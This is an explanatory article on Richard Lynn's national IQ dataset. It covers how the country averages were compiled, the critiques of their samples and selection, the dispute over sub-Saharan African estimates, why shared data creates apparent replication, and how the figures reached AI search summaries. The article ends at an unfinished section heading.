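# How contested research on group differences spreads through citations, AI systems and public argument

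## What makes a claim about group differences contested, and how does it reach an AI system?

A group-difference claim is a claim that groups of people differ on average in some trait or outcome, for example that girls read better than boys or that one country's citizens score higher than another's on intelligence tests. These claims often include a cause for the difference. Some are as well supported as anything in social science, but others rest on a few dozen test papers.

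The most heated disputes are about race and intelligence. Critics use the term "race science" for work arguing that races differ innately in intelligence or behaviour, while supporters often call the position "hereditarian". The dispute is about a century old, but the contested figures have recently begun to appear in search summaries and chatbot answers, where they reach people who have never heard of it.

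### One number's route

The "average IQ" of Sierra Leone is based on 119 people who sat a test in 1966, according to *What is race science?* (2024), a primer from the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate. The psychologist Richard Lynn gathered results like these from published studies. In 2002 he and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published them as a table of country averages, the national IQ dataset, which Lynn and David Becker last revised in 2019. *National Mean IQ Estimates* (Warne, 2022), a partial defence of the dataset, describes how the compilers built the newest version. They converted each sample's average score to the IQ scale, corrected it for the age of the test and for the country that supplied the test's norms, and then averaged each country's samples. For countries with no samples, which Warne counts as 52 out of 201, they used figures from neighbouring countries.

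Researchers then download the table. Lynn and Vanhanen wanted to know whether average IQ correlates with national income, and economists, biologists and political scientists have since used the same numbers for other purposes. Rebecca Sear, a psychology professor at Brunel University who wants journals to retract such papers, had listed 174 of them when she shared her list for Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of 'fundamentally flawed' database*. A reader of one of these papers typically sees a correlation across many countries but nothing about the 119 people.

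Websites then copy the numbers, not always accurately. Vedantu's *List of Countries with the Lowest IQ (2024)*, from an education company, gives both Sierra Leone and neighbouring Liberia 45.07, though two separate rounds of testing would be unlikely to match to the second decimal place. Techpoint Africa's *Countries with the lowest average IQ* puts Sierra Leone at 69. Pulse Ghana's *10 countries with the lowest IQ* (2024) gives it 91 and still lists it first. Different editions of the table may explain some of the spread, but a score of 91 at the top of a lowest-IQ ranking looks like carelessness.

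Such figures can then reach AI systems. In October 2024, Wired reported that Google's AI-written summary had answered the query "Sierra Leone IQ" with 45.07. The figure came from Lynn's dataset, which Microsoft's Copilot and the search company Perplexity were also using, according to Mind Matters' account of the Wired story. A figure can mislead readers without anyone lying if those who copy it leave out where it came from.

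### What the number means

IQ is a relative measure. Test-makers give a test to a norm sample, work out its mean and its standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean), and rescale the results so that the mean becomes 100 and the standard deviation 15:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − norm mean) ÷ norm standard deviation

About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115 on an IQ scale (Asher, 2026, *'It's rigged'*), and roughly two in a hundred score below 70. The national IQ dataset sets the British mean at 100, so its figure of 45.07 for Sierra Leone places the average person there almost 3.7 standard deviations below the British mean. If scores follow a bell curve, about one Briton in 8,000 would score lower. Anyone who knows the scale will suspect the sample or the test before believing that a whole country has an average this low.

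An IQ score also doesn't show what caused it. Warne stresses that IQ describes how people perform now and cannot reveal the inborn potential of a person or a nation, and that a low group average can come from poor schooling, unfamiliar test materials or faults in the test itself.

### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about group differences often go wrong because someone uses evidence about one question to answer another. The questions are whether anyone has measured a gap, what causes it, and what, if anything, follows for individuals or for policy.

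Some measured gaps are well documented. *Racial IQ Differences among Transracial Adoptees*, a re-analysis of adoption studies, begins by stating that Black, White and East Asian people have different average IQs, and calls the reasons controversial. Large school tests also show differences between countries. One example is the OECD's PISA, which tests representative samples of 15-year-olds from each school system and included 81 countries and economies in 2022.

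To measure a gap properly, researchers need samples that represent the groups and a test that works the same way in each. The Sierra Leone figure does not come from a representative sample. Finding a test that works the same way in every group is harder, because even puzzles without words depend on some practice with paper or building blocks, as Hope Not Hate points out, and a child who has rarely been to school may have had none. So even with representative samples, a gap in scores can exaggerate a gap in ability.

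Hereditarians hold that genes explain most of the average IQ differences among East Asian, White and Black people. Arthur Jensen, the Berkeley psychologist who restarted the debate in 1969, more mildly called a strong genetic role in the Black–White gap a "not unreasonable hypothesis" (Feldman, 2014, *Echoes of the Past*), but he went on to infer that educational programmes could not succeed. Philippe Rushton and Lynn added an evolutionary account, in which the colder climates outside Africa selected for intelligence. Hereditarians see themselves as reporting facts and their critics as letting moral discomfort settle an empirical question.

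Genetic explanations of racial gaps lack mainstream support. *Confronting Scientific Racism in Psychology* (Bird, Jackson and Winston, 2024) describes a strong scientific consensus against them.

Jensen's case relied on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic variation. Narrow-sense heritability is the additive genetic variance divided by the total variance in the trait (h² = V_A ÷ V_P). Both variances describe differences among people within one population, so the fraction doesn't measure the difference between two populations' averages. If a gardener sows one bag of mixed seed in two plots, one with good soil and one with bad, the differences in height within each plot may be almost wholly genetic, while the difference between the plots is entirely due to soil. Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, recount how early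 models by Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman showed that heritability can mislead even within a group, because what parents pass on through upbringing can look like high heritability.

Population genetics also offers little support for hereditarian claims. About 93% of human genetic variation lies within populations and only about 4% between continents. The statistician A. W. F. Edwards objected that such figures leave out correlations between genes, which together can show where someone's ancestors lived. Lala and Feldman accept that ancestry can be inferred this way, but answer that Edwards confused geographical origin with race, because variation that changes gradually across a map would also reveal origins even if no races existed. The ability to sort people by ancestry does not make the resulting groups likely to differ in a trait that depends on many genes.

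Newer arguments use polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. *Interpreting polygenic scores, polygenic adaptation, and human phenotypic differences* warns that a difference in these scores between populations gives little information about whether genes cause a difference in the trait.

Expert opinion has not always looked so one-sided. In a survey of academics that Mark Snyderman and Stanley Rothman published in 1988, 45% attributed the Black–White gap to genes and environment together. Eric Turkheimer, a behaviour geneticist who reviewed the book when it was new, revisits the survey in *The Cofnas Manifesto* (2026). He calls the questionnaire flawed and the sample very unrepresentative, and notes that 53% chose environment alone, said the evidence was insufficient or declined to answer. Only 1% chose genes alone. The survey shows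 that a partly genetic view once had some support among academics, but it is weak evidence of what specialists thought even then, and it predates modern genomics.

Even if a gap between two groups is real, group membership is a poor guide to any one person's score. If the gap were 15 IQ points and both groups had the usual spread of scores, about one person in six in the lower-scoring group would still beat the average of the higher-scoring one. Most of the variation in the 2022 PISA mathematics test was also within school systems. *Average IQ by Country* (Warne, 2026) reports that differences between systems accounted for about 31% of the variation in scores, and for only 12% among OECD countries. The article is on the website of a test vendor where Warne is chief scientist.

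The policy dispute is about values as much as data. The philosopher Neven Sesardic has argued that if racial inequalities turned out to be biological, the strongest reason to fight them would disappear. That does not follow for anyone who thinks society owes people help whatever the source of their disadvantage, just as people with short sight get glasses even when it is inherited. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas treats hereditarianism as true. He predicts that a merit-based Harvard's student body would be 0.7% Black and wants people to accept that outcome. Tezuka (2026), writing under a pseudonym in *The Equality Paradox*, answers the charge that hereditarianism does harm by blaming the assumption that all groups have equal average ability.

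Turkheimer's argument relies on inductive risk, the philosophical principle that the more damage a false conclusion would do, the more evidence one should demand before accepting it. He is asking for a high standard of evidence, and the evidence on what causes group differences is nowhere near meeting it. Hereditarians often misread his argument as a plea to reject a truth because it is ugly.

### Contested, discredited, replicated, retracted

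A claim is contested when informed specialists still disagree about it and someone can state what they disagree on. It is discredited when the journal or the original researchers have withdrawn the main evidence for it, or when other researchers have shown that evidence to be wrong or overturned it by re-analysis. A writer who uses either word without giving the reason conveys little more than disapproval.

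Adoption studies are one example of contested evidence. Hereditarians cite studies in which, among children adopted by White parents, East Asian children scored highest on average, Black children lowest, and mixed-race children in between. They conclude that home environment cannot explain the gap. *Racial IQ Differences among Transracial Adoptees* examines whether the ordering in these studies is real or an artifact, a dispute that better data could narrow. Even if the ordering were confirmed, it would remain unclear how much the children's experiences before adoption, and their treatment by schools and strangers afterwards, contributed to it. The larger claim that genes explain racial gaps is also contested, but the sides are not evenly split, as hereditarians are a small minority.

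One discredited claim comes from "Likely Electromagnetic Foundations of Gender Inequality", a 2023 paper by Federico León in *Cross-Cultural Research* that used the national IQ dataset. Sear complained to the journal. According to Retraction Watch, its editor and publisher decided that the original peer review had fallen short of the journal's standards, commissioned a new review and retracted the paper with León's agreement. The claim has therefore lost its published support, which is a good reason to call it discredited, although the retraction is not proof of the opposite.

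Retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, which usually stays readable with a warning on it. An expression of concern is a milder notice that a paper may be unreliable; by Retraction Watch's count, three of Lynn's own papers have one. Replication means testing a claim again. A replication is independent only if its errors are unrelated to those in the original test, so fifty papers reporting the same correlation from the same table are not fifty independent tests.

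### Where the literature came from

The Pioneer Fund appears repeatedly in this history. Wickliffe Draper set it up in New York in 1937 to support the study of heredity and human differences. One of its first projects was distributing a Nazi propaganda film to American churches and schools. Lynn later became the fund's president.

The public argument has come in waves. *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy* lists 1916, when Lewis Terman introduced mental tests in the United States, the early 1950s, the years after Jensen's article, and the aftermath of *The Bell Curve*. Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray published that book in 1994, and it brought the question of race and IQ to a mass readership. Critics attacked its data and inferences, and Linda Gottfredson organised a public letter defending it in the Wall Street Journal. Turkheimer says that Murray has always hedged on race, and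 Cofnas now criticises Murray for timidity.

Journals never stopped publishing such work. Bird and colleagues count more than 350 articles and books since 2012 that treat folk racial categories as biologically meaningful and attribute group gaps at least partly to genes. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues reviewed that list in *Content meta-analysis of a racial hereditarian research "bibliography"* and report minimal support for the model of "scientific racism" based on it, so the size of this literature is also disputed.

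The present revival is mostly online. According to an extract from the Wired story that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, the Human Diversity Foundation was founded in 2022 with money from the technology entrepreneur Andrew Conru and succeeded the Pioneer Fund. The blog Astral Codex Ten has defended Lynn's estimates to a wide readership while admitting that Lynn often used unrepresentative samples. In August 2026 the writer Richard Hanania claimed in an essay that race science had won and that most serious scientists privately knew it. Turkheimer (2026) replied in *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence* that Hanania offered no evidence, only the intuition that groups that look different must also differ in mind.

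### Two ways into a machine

All this text is available to AI companies, and a claim in it can reach a chatbot's answer by two routes. One is through the training corpus, the text used to train a language model. If a figure appears on hundreds of pages, the model is more likely to reproduce it, even if all those pages took it from a single table. Developers can adjust the result by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples, such as answers that add a warning about weak data.

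The other route is AI search, in which a system retrieves web pages and has a language model write an answer from them. The model can then repeat the figure without having learned it in training. Google responded to the Wired story by saying that some queries have few good pages to draw on, a response repeated in Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of 'Race Science'*. This is plausible for "Sierra Leone IQ", since people who distrust the table seldom publish a rival number. The summaries have also gained a chat box since 2024. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment Google Search* (2026) describes it as appearing beneath every summary and taking the user straight into a conversation with the AI.

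The two routes need different fixes. An engineer can stop a search system from using a bad page without changing the model. Removing a single page can't correct a figure that the model learned in training, so developers have to retrain the model or teach it to answer differently.

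## How was the national IQ dataset built, and what is wrong with it?

Lynn had been compiling national averages for more than twenty years before his table became well known. His first list, in 1978, covered 23 countries. The 2002 book with Vanhanen covered 185, but only 81 of them had any test results, according to Schweizer Monat's *The worldwide distribution of intelligence*. Lynn and Vanhanen estimated the figures for the other 104, more than half of the table, from neighbouring countries.

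The 2019 edition covers 201 countries and is mostly the work of David Becker, a German intelligence researcher. *Solid Numbers, Missed Opportunities* (Kirkegaard, 2019), a largely favourable review, reports that it draws on 667 studies. Kirkegaard has an unpaid affiliation with Lynn's institute. By Warne's count, 131 countries have results from IQ tests and another 18 from school tests only. For the remaining 52, Lynn and Becker estimated scores from those of neighbouring countries.

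### From test papers to a national average

Lynn and Becker started with published studies in which people from a given country had taken an intelligence test. Many of these had another purpose, such as finding out whether a treatment for parasites helped schoolchildren. The compilers recorded each study's average score, how many people took the test, how old they were, and when and where they took it.

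They then converted the average to the scale on which the British mean is 100, starting from the norms, or scoring tables, in the test's manual. Norms go out of date, because average scores rose through the twentieth century. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn, and a meta-analysis that Warne cites puts it at about 2.8 points a decade. People who take an old test therefore look better than they should. The compilers also adjust for the country that supplied the norms. Americans average slightly below Britons on this scale, so a group measured against American norms loses 2.5 points. In simplified form:

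British-scale IQ = IQ on the test's own norms − (yearly rise × age of the norms in years) − norm-country adjustment

Suppose schoolchildren score 80 on a test with American norms that are 20 years old. The Flynn correction, at 2.8 points a decade, subtracts 5.6 points, and the correction for using American norms subtracts another 2.5, so the compilers enter 71.9 in the dataset. They use different Flynn rates for different tests and regions. Each correction is reasonable in principle, but if the assumed rise in scores is wrong by one point a decade, the result from a test with 40-year-old norms will be wrong by four points.

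When a country has several samples, the compilers give more weight to larger and higher-rated ones. The ratings come from a checklist on which a nationally representative sample gets a full point, a sample from one region gets half a point, and a sample of people tested outside their country of birth gets none. A sample also gets a full point if the test was standardised in Britain, though this has no bearing on how well the sample represents its country.

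The choice of average matters most when data are scarce. In *Bad Science, Good Politics*, McLaughlin found two samples for Haiti in the spreadsheet. One was of 133 six-year-olds from farming families, who averaged 96.85, and the other was of 54 children in a food-aid programme, entered at 60. A plain average of the two gives 78, while weighting by sample size gives 86.

Lynn and Becker also converted the results of international school tests into IQs, using the mean and spread of British pupils' scores. If a country had both kinds of figure, they averaged the two. South Africa's figure is 79.6 from IQ tests and about 60 from school tests, which gives a combined figure of 69.8. In both Egypt and Vietnam, the highest and lowest available averages are more than 20 points apart, so a researcher who uses the table has to say which column the numbers come from.

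To fill the remaining gaps, the compilers averaged the IQs of the three neighbours with the longest shared borders, weighted by border length. For islands, they used an unweighted average of the three nearest countries with data. They estimated the figures for 21 of 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa this way.

Kirkegaard defends the practice. Neighbouring countries tend to have similar scores, and the countries without data are mostly poor, so leaving them out would distort any worldwide analysis. But Warne checked the method against school results from countries that later turned out to have them. Compared with one set of results, converted to the IQ scale, the imputed figure was 17 points too high for Paraguay and 16 points too low for Senegal. Across the eight imputed countries in that comparison, the correlation between the imputed scores and the converted school results was −.38. A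 second set of school results gave a correlation of .14, and a third gave .56, which Warne calls the only evidence in favour of the imputed scores.

### Somalia's 67.7

McLaughlin traces Somalia's IQ figure of 67.7 to a single 2015 study, which tested 2,440 children and teenagers aged 8 to 18 who were living in the Dadaab refugee camps in Kenya. The test was made up of geometric patterns. Lynn co-wrote the study and published it in *Mankind Quarterly*, a journal that segregationists and eugenicists founded in 1960. He sat on its editorial board for decades.

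The usual complaint about the dataset is that its samples are tiny, and some are: Angola's figure comes from 19 people. Warne answers with a standard formula for the margin of error around an average:

95% margin of error = ±1.96 × 15 ÷ √n

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and n is the number of people tested. With 96 people the margin is three points either way, and all but five of the 131 countries with IQ tests do at least that well. But the formula only covers the luck of the draw in a random sample. Applied to the Somali study it gives a margin of about 0.6 points, which would be impressively precise if the researchers had drawn 2,440 children at random from Somalia. They tested children in refugee camps in another country, and testing ten times as many there would not have made the sample any more representative.

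Another problem with the study is that its IQ scores depend on the children's age. Older children solved more of the puzzles than younger ones, with the boys' average rising from 13.7 right answers at age 8 to 21.2 at age 18. After conversion to British norms, however, the IQs fall by almost 20 points over the same ages. McLaughlin argues that this happens because British norms reflect British schooling, so children whose schooling has been interrupted fall further behind every year. Whatever the cause, Somalia's national figure would have been noticeably higher if the researchers had tested only the younger children.

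One of McLaughlin's arguments doesn't work. He contrasts the standard deviation among the 18-year-old boys, which was 59% of their average score, with 15% on the IQ scale. The 15% is meaningless because the IQ scale has no true zero and its mean of 100 is only a convention. The boys' raw scores are still informative. With an average of 21.2 and a standard deviation of 12.6, they can't follow a bell curve, because two standard deviations below the average would be a negative number of right answers. Many of the boys probably scored close to zero, and a single average describes such a group badly.

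Lynn and Vanhanen's 2006 figure for Equatorial Guinea came, by mistake, from children with intellectual disabilities in Spain, according to a paper that dropped the country from its analysis for that reason. A reader quoted the paper in a comment on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Jelte Wicherts lays down the stats on IQ* (2010). McLaughlin traces Ethiopia's figure to 134 children in an orphanage. He also counts 89 studies in the current spreadsheet whose citations suggest they dealt with nutrition, deworming or similar treatments. That count may overstate the problem, because the compilers may have used scores from a healthy comparison group rather than from the sick children. Warne also notes that the 2019 edition dropped many of the samples that earlier critics had singled out.

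### Seventy or eighty?

The longest argument has been about sub-Saharan Africa, where most of the lowest figures are. Lynn's books give the region's average as 68. The psychologist Jelte Wicherts, with Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas, tried to check this with a systematic review, in which reviewers state their rules for including studies and apply them to every study they find. *A systematic literature review of the average IQ of sub-Saharan Africans* (2010) covered tests other than Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used set of pattern puzzles, and found an average of about 82.

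Lynn and his collaborator Gerhard Meisenberg replied that many of the review's samples were unrepresentative, often because they came from elites. They rejected 18 of its 44 samples, added two, and got an average IQ of 69. By then the two teams had compared calculations and agreed almost perfectly on the average of nearly every sample, so their disagreement was mainly about which samples to count.

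Wicherts's team wanted the average for healthy people and left out samples with health problems or faulty testing. One was a group of Senegalese children who had suffered from malaria and had taken an altered version of the test. They averaged 75, and Lynn and Meisenberg left them out too. But Lynn and Meisenberg kept another group of children who took the same altered test while ill with malaria and averaged 59. Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas (2010), in *The dangers of unsystematic selection methods and the representativeness of 46 samples*, give further examples of rules that Lynn and Meisenberg applied to high-scoring groups and not to low-scoring ones:

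| Reason for leaving a sample out | Sample left out (average IQ) | Similar sample kept (average IQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Too well educated | English-speaking South Africans, tested to set norms for an adult test (84) | Immigrants to Belgium who had all finished high school (70) |
| Fee-paying school | Children in Nigeria (96) | Two groups from fee-paying schools (59 and 72) |
| Ages unknown | One group of children (91) | Five groups (63 to 72) |
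| No official norms | 803 Nigerians (95) | A group scored by a substitute method (74), although British norms existed and gave 84 |
| Results too uneven | Children who averaged 69.5 at ages 5 to 6 and 94.2 at ages 7 to 12 | Sudanese children who averaged 50 on a drawing test and 94 on a test without a pencil (69) |

A few examples could be due to chance, so Wicherts and colleagues also tested statistically what predicted which samples Lynn and Meisenberg kept. Two doctoral students rated all 46 samples on five features: random selection, stratification (choosing people so that groups such as social classes appear in planned proportions), good health, ordinary social background, and whether the original researchers had called the sample representative. The students knew neither the samples' average IQs nor either team's verdict on them. Wicherts also rated the samples, but he knew the IQs.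 Together the five features explained less than 7% of the variation in which samples Lynn and Meisenberg kept, which was not statistically significant. The samples' average IQ explained 56%. Lynn and Meisenberg had kept every sample that averaged below 70 and none that averaged above 85.

Lynn's side can reasonably reply that a link between IQ and exclusion doesn't prove bias by itself, because pupils at elite schools tend to score higher and removing elite samples will therefore remove high scores. The raters also agreed least about social background, the feature that matters most to Lynn's complaint. People can honestly disagree about particular samples, but the reply doesn't explain why fees counted against a group that averaged 96 and not against groups that averaged 59 and 72.

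When Wicherts and colleagues pooled all 109 of their samples without selection, the average across 37,811 test-takers was 76.5, compared with Lynn's 69. To get down to 69, they would have had to drop every sample above 74.5, which together included two-thirds of the people tested. Their own estimate of 80 is a little higher than the pooled average, perhaps partly because they excluded sick people. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how healthy people perform, but is less suitable for describing a whole population in which malaria is common.

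The two sides had a similar exchange over Raven's test. Lynn picked the samples he considered representative and estimated an average IQ of 67 for sub-Saharan Africans. In *Another failure to replicate Lynn's estimate of the average IQ of sub-Saharan Africans*, his critics used only samples drawn by stratified or clustered random methods and could not reproduce his result. Neither side conceded much. *Are Richard Lynn's national IQ estimates flawed?* (Carl, 2025), which is sympathetic to Lynn, calls the debate unresolved, but also reports that Nathan Cofnas, himself a hereditarian, considers Lynn's work on national IQ "profoundly flawed".

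Lynn's figure of about 70 looks discredited as a summary of the African studies available in 2010, because a re-analysis with open rules overturned it. The true average remains contested. Wicherts and colleagues don't dispute that African samples score well below 100 on British norms. They find this unsurprising, since African scores may still rise through the Flynn effect and Western tests often work poorly in Africa.

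### Whether the scores are comparable

Rebecca Sear argues in a 2023 article for LSE that even perfect sampling would not fix the dataset, because every cognitive test involves cultural assumptions and puts people with little formal schooling at a disadvantage. In her view, nobody can produce a figure for each nation's intelligence that is comparable worldwide. She also told Retraction Watch that the samples for some nations contain too many children and rural people, and Asher quotes her saying that a national IQ needs data representative of the country's population. Asher notes that many countries have no such data.

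Warne defends the use of children's scores on the grounds that an IQ score compares each person with others of the same age, so an average from ten-year-olds can in principle represent a country. He adds that the national figures agree fairly well with an OECD test of adults. This defense is good for countries where nearly everyone goes to school, but much weaker for a population like the one in Dadaab, whose IQs drop by almost 20 points between childhood and adulthood.

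The cultural objection is harder to answer. A fair comparison needs what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that two people with the same ability should get the same score whichever group they belong to. Warne cites a study he co-wrote of 97 samples from 31 non-Western countries. In 94 of them, people who did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others, as in the West, so a single general factor could summarise their results. That supports the idea that the tests measure something coherent within each country, but it doesn't put countries on a common scale. A test that understates everyone's ability in one country by the same amount will still rank people there correctly, but their scores can't be fairly compared with those from another country. The study itself warns against using it to compare nations.

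There is little evidence on whether test scores can be compared between countries, and some of it suggests they can't. Kirkegaard describes an analysis of an international mathematics test that found scores comparable between the United States and Australia, and between Japan and South Korea, but not between the United States and Japan. If schoolchildren's mathematics scores aren't comparable between two rich countries with universal schooling, there is little reason to assume that scores on pattern puzzles are comparable between Britain and a refugee camp. Kirkegaard accepts that researchers can't simply treat a gap between nations as the same kind of thing as a gap between two people in one nation.

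Raven's test is a less certain guide to intelligence in sub-Saharan Africa than in Britain, yet 89% of the 98 samples that McLaughlin counts behind the region's figures used only some version of it. *Raven's test performance of sub-Saharan Africans*, a review by Wicherts and colleagues, found that the test was about as reliable there as in the West and about as good at predicting other outcomes. But its scores agreed relatively poorly with those from other cognitive tests, and it was a relatively weak indicator of general intelligence.

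### What Becker changed

Critics of the earlier editions had complained about opaque methods and faulty arithmetic, and Becker set out to fix both. He recalculated every figure from the original publications. He and Lynn dropped any publication they couldn't obtain, which removed 216 of about 730 sources. They published the spreadsheet with notes on each sample, so anyone can look up who took which test in each country. Warne says few meta-analyses offer this much detail. Without it, McLaughlin could not have traced Somalia's figure.

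Becker also changed how the dataset treats very low scores. The norms in a test manual stop at some minimum, often equivalent to an IQ of 60 or 65, and Lynn had given that minimum to any sample that fell below it. Becker extrapolated the norms downwards, which allowed averages in the 40s, such as the 48 that Kirkegaard reports for Guatemala. The compilers advise users to raise anything under 60 to 60. In the spreadsheet that McLaughlin examined, 43 samples have a value of exactly 60. They include all eight from Nepal, whose unadjusted averages ranged from 40.7 to 48.3, so Nepal's final figure is largely a result of this rule.

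Most countries' scores changed little between the 2012 and 2019 editions. The median change was three points, but eighteen countries' scores changed by ten or more. Nicaragua's fell by 24 and Haiti's rose by 22, which shows how little data some of the figures were based on. These revisions also explain some of the confusion online, since people who quote 67 for Haiti are probably using an edition that its compilers have since replaced.

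Kirkegaard checked whether the recalculation had exposed a bias against Africans. If Lynn had biased his earlier calculations downwards for African countries, a neutral recalculation should have raised their scores more than those of other countries. Kirkegaard found no such relationship, and less developed countries scored slightly lower in the new edition. This is decent evidence that Lynn's arithmetic was not biased, but Wicherts had criticised his selection of studies. Becker worked from sources that Lynn supplied, so if Lynn had passed over studies with high African scores, redoing the arithmetic on the studies he kept would not correct the omission.

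Wicherts told Retraction Watch that Becker had dealt with some methodological issues in the new edition, but that the database "inherited many of the fundamental flaws" of Lynn's work, which he called unsystematic and biased towards Lynn's expectations. He would not recommend using the database in peer-reviewed research until someone has validated it rigorously. Becker did not respond to Retraction Watch's request for comment.

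### Warne's middle position

Warne wants researchers neither to accept the scores without reservation nor to throw out the whole dataset. He starts from the professional standards for psychological testing, under which validity depends on how a score is used, so on this view it makes little sense to call the entire dataset valid or invalid. A national average might be good enough to show that poor countries with weak schools do badly on cognitive tests, but useless for conclusions about inborn ability.

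Warne defends the dataset mainly by pointing to its agreement with other data, since countries with high figures also tend to do well on school tests that other researchers compiled. These countries are also richer, healthier and better governed on average. Given these correlations, the numbers are very unlikely to be pure noise. But the correlations don't show that the numbers measure intelligence, because a test that mostly measured schooling, nutrition and familiarity with puzzles would produce the same pattern. Warne grants much of this. He uses "IQ" as shorthand for test performance and warns that reading it as a country's level of intelligence is sometimes unjustified.

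Many critics find the lowest figures absurd because they would put most of a nation in the range that Western psychologists associate with intellectual disability. Warne correctly replies that the diagnosis also requires a person to function poorly compared with peers, and he argues that a whole population can't be impaired compared with itself. But if an adult who scores 60 in one country farms, trades and raises a family like everyone around them, while an adult with the same score in Britain typically needs support, the score probably doesn't measure the same thing in both places, which was Sear's objection.

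Warne reports that the compilers' ratings of data quality have almost no correlation with the samples' average IQs (r = −.004), and he concludes that poor samples are not lowering the estimates. The calculation is useful, but it covers only the samples in the dataset, so it can't show whether Lynn left out good ones. It also assumes that the rating checklist is sound, including the credit it gives for British norms.

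Warne answers the complaints about arithmetic and documentation well, and partly answers those about small samples and child samples. He agrees with the critics that the imputed scores are poor. He does much less to answer the complaints about how Lynn selected studies and about comparing scores across cultures, which matter most for the African figures that people quote.

Warne has also become more critical in his recent writing. In his 2026 article, subtitled "Why the Rankings Are Unreliable", he objects that compilations of national averages pool studies from very different decades without consistently correcting for the Flynn effect. This objection is hard to reconcile with his 2022 paper, in which he praised Lynn and Becker for improving that correction.

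## Why can a flawed finding look well replicated?

Rebecca Sear lists 174 papers as using the national IQ dataset. Papers like these repeatedly find that countries with high listed IQs are richer, healthier and better governed. Because they take their IQ figures from the same source, their agreement doesn't show that 174 teams checked the figures and found them sound. If the number for Somalia is wrong, it is wrong in every paper that uses it. This is apparent replication, in which studies agree but share data, methods or sources, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

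Many people who use the table probably never think about this. One researcher with several papers on Sear's list told Retraction Watch anonymously that they hadn't understood how deep the controversy was when they wrote the papers. The researcher also said that researchers in developing countries are far from such debates and under pressure to publish. Sear adds that journal editors outside psychology may not know the dataset has problems.

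### What 174 papers are worth

Statisticians have a standard way to discount studies that share errors. Suppose that k studies estimate the same quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two studies have a correlation of r. The effective number of studies, meaning how many independent studies the whole set is worth, is:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

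The formula follows from how averaging affects errors. If the k studies are independent, their errors partly cancel out, and the error variance of the average is 1/k that of a single study. Errors that the studies share don't cancel, so the variance of the average becomes (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k times that of a single study. The studies all count in full when r is 0, but together they are worth only one study when r is 1, because they all make the same mistake.

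For Sear's 174 papers, an r of 0.5 gives an effective number of 174 ÷ 87.5, or about 2, and an r of 0.9 gives 174 ÷ 156.7, or about 1.1. The real r is unknown, so these values are only illustrative, but even an r of 0.1 would reduce the 174 papers to nine or ten. More papers would hardly raise the effective number, because it can't exceed 1 ÷ r. At an r of 0.5, even a thousand papers would count as no more than two.

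If a single study is typically off by 10 IQ points, the average of 174 independent studies will typically be off by less than one point. If the studies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will typically be off by about seven points.

The formula has limits here because the 174 papers address different questions. One is about infectious disease and another about scores on a graduate admissions exam, and each may contain good new data on its own subject. The discount applies to the IQ column that the papers share. The same arithmetic would apply to a dozen papers on one genetic cohort, or to several chatbots trained on the same web pages.

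Collections of averages can mislead in the same way. Warne lists 16 sets of average IQs for the world's regions, and 14 of them put sub-Saharan Africa between 68 and 71. These sets are less independent than they look, because 13 of the 16 are by Lynn and his colleagues or build partly on their work. The other three come from separate teams that used only school tests, and their data overlap too.

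Even studies with separate data can share an error if journals don't publish null results, meaning studies that looked for an effect and found none. Everyone who reads the journals then misses the same evidence. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on publication bias and AI systems that do research, describes how this can make citations seem to converge on a conclusion. One of its examples is ego depletion, the once popular idea that self-control runs down with use, which failed a large test across many laboratories in 2016.

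### The match with school tests

Defenders of the dataset have a better argument than the number of papers. They compare its figures with scores that Lynn had no part in producing, mostly from school tests. Besides PISA, these tests include TIMSS (mathematics and science) and PIRLS (reading). Many poor countries take part only in regional tests, so several teams have put the results of different tests on a single scale. In 2020 Patel and Sandefur linked the scales of four tests by giving pupils in one part of India a mixture of questions from them. In 2021 Noam Angrist and colleagues published scores for 164 countries in a database affiliated with the World Bank. Gust and colleagues followed in 2022 with scores for 159 countries, 33 of them estimated.

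Warne correlated all three sets with two kinds of average in Lynn and Becker's table:

| Learning scores | Correlation with averages from IQ tests | Correlation with averages from PISA, TIMSS and PIRLS |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank | .811 (112 countries) | .966 (98 countries) |
| Gust and colleagues | .812 (113 countries) | .936 (95 countries) |
| Patel and Sandefur | .787 (62 countries) | .941 (64 countries) |

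The correlations above .9 compare measures that draw partly on the same school tests, so quoting .966 as a replication means counting many of the same pupils twice. The correlation of .811 is much better evidence, because the IQ tests and the World Bank scores have no data in common. Lynn and Becker's IQ-test averages also correlate at .777 with their own conversion of PISA, TIMSS and PIRLS results. The two sets of averages combined correlate at .744 with an OECD test of adults.

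The blogger Cremieux makes the same case more confidently in *National IQs Are Valid*. He reports a correlation of .83 between Lynn's estimates and the World Bank scores, which rises to .89 without the countries whose figures Lynn filled in from their neighbours. He also defends the filled-in figures. Those in the 2002 edition correlate with the World Bank scores at .72, compared with the .14 Warne found for the 2019 edition, and they test the method more broadly because the 2002 edition had far more gaps to fill. Cremieux still advises anyone unhappy with the filled-in figures to leave them out.

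These correlations are good evidence that the dataset contains real information about where people do well on tests. Sear told Retraction Watch that the dataset has "absolutely no scientific merit whatsoever", which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of .811 across 112 countries.

The match is less steady within regions. In southern and eastern Africa, correlations with a regional school test range from about .73 to .87. In Latin America the figure is .547 across 19 countries, or .633 without Cuba, whose early scores Warne considers unrealistically high. In a study of six large Latin American cities, the correlation is .842 without Peru and .129 with it. There are decent reasons for leaving out both countries. In the Peruvian sample, for example, 92% of the pupils attended private schools. But a correlation that depends so heavily on excluding one country is weak evidence. The worldwide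 correlations are steadier partly because the differences between rich and poor regions are so large.

### The right order with the wrong gaps

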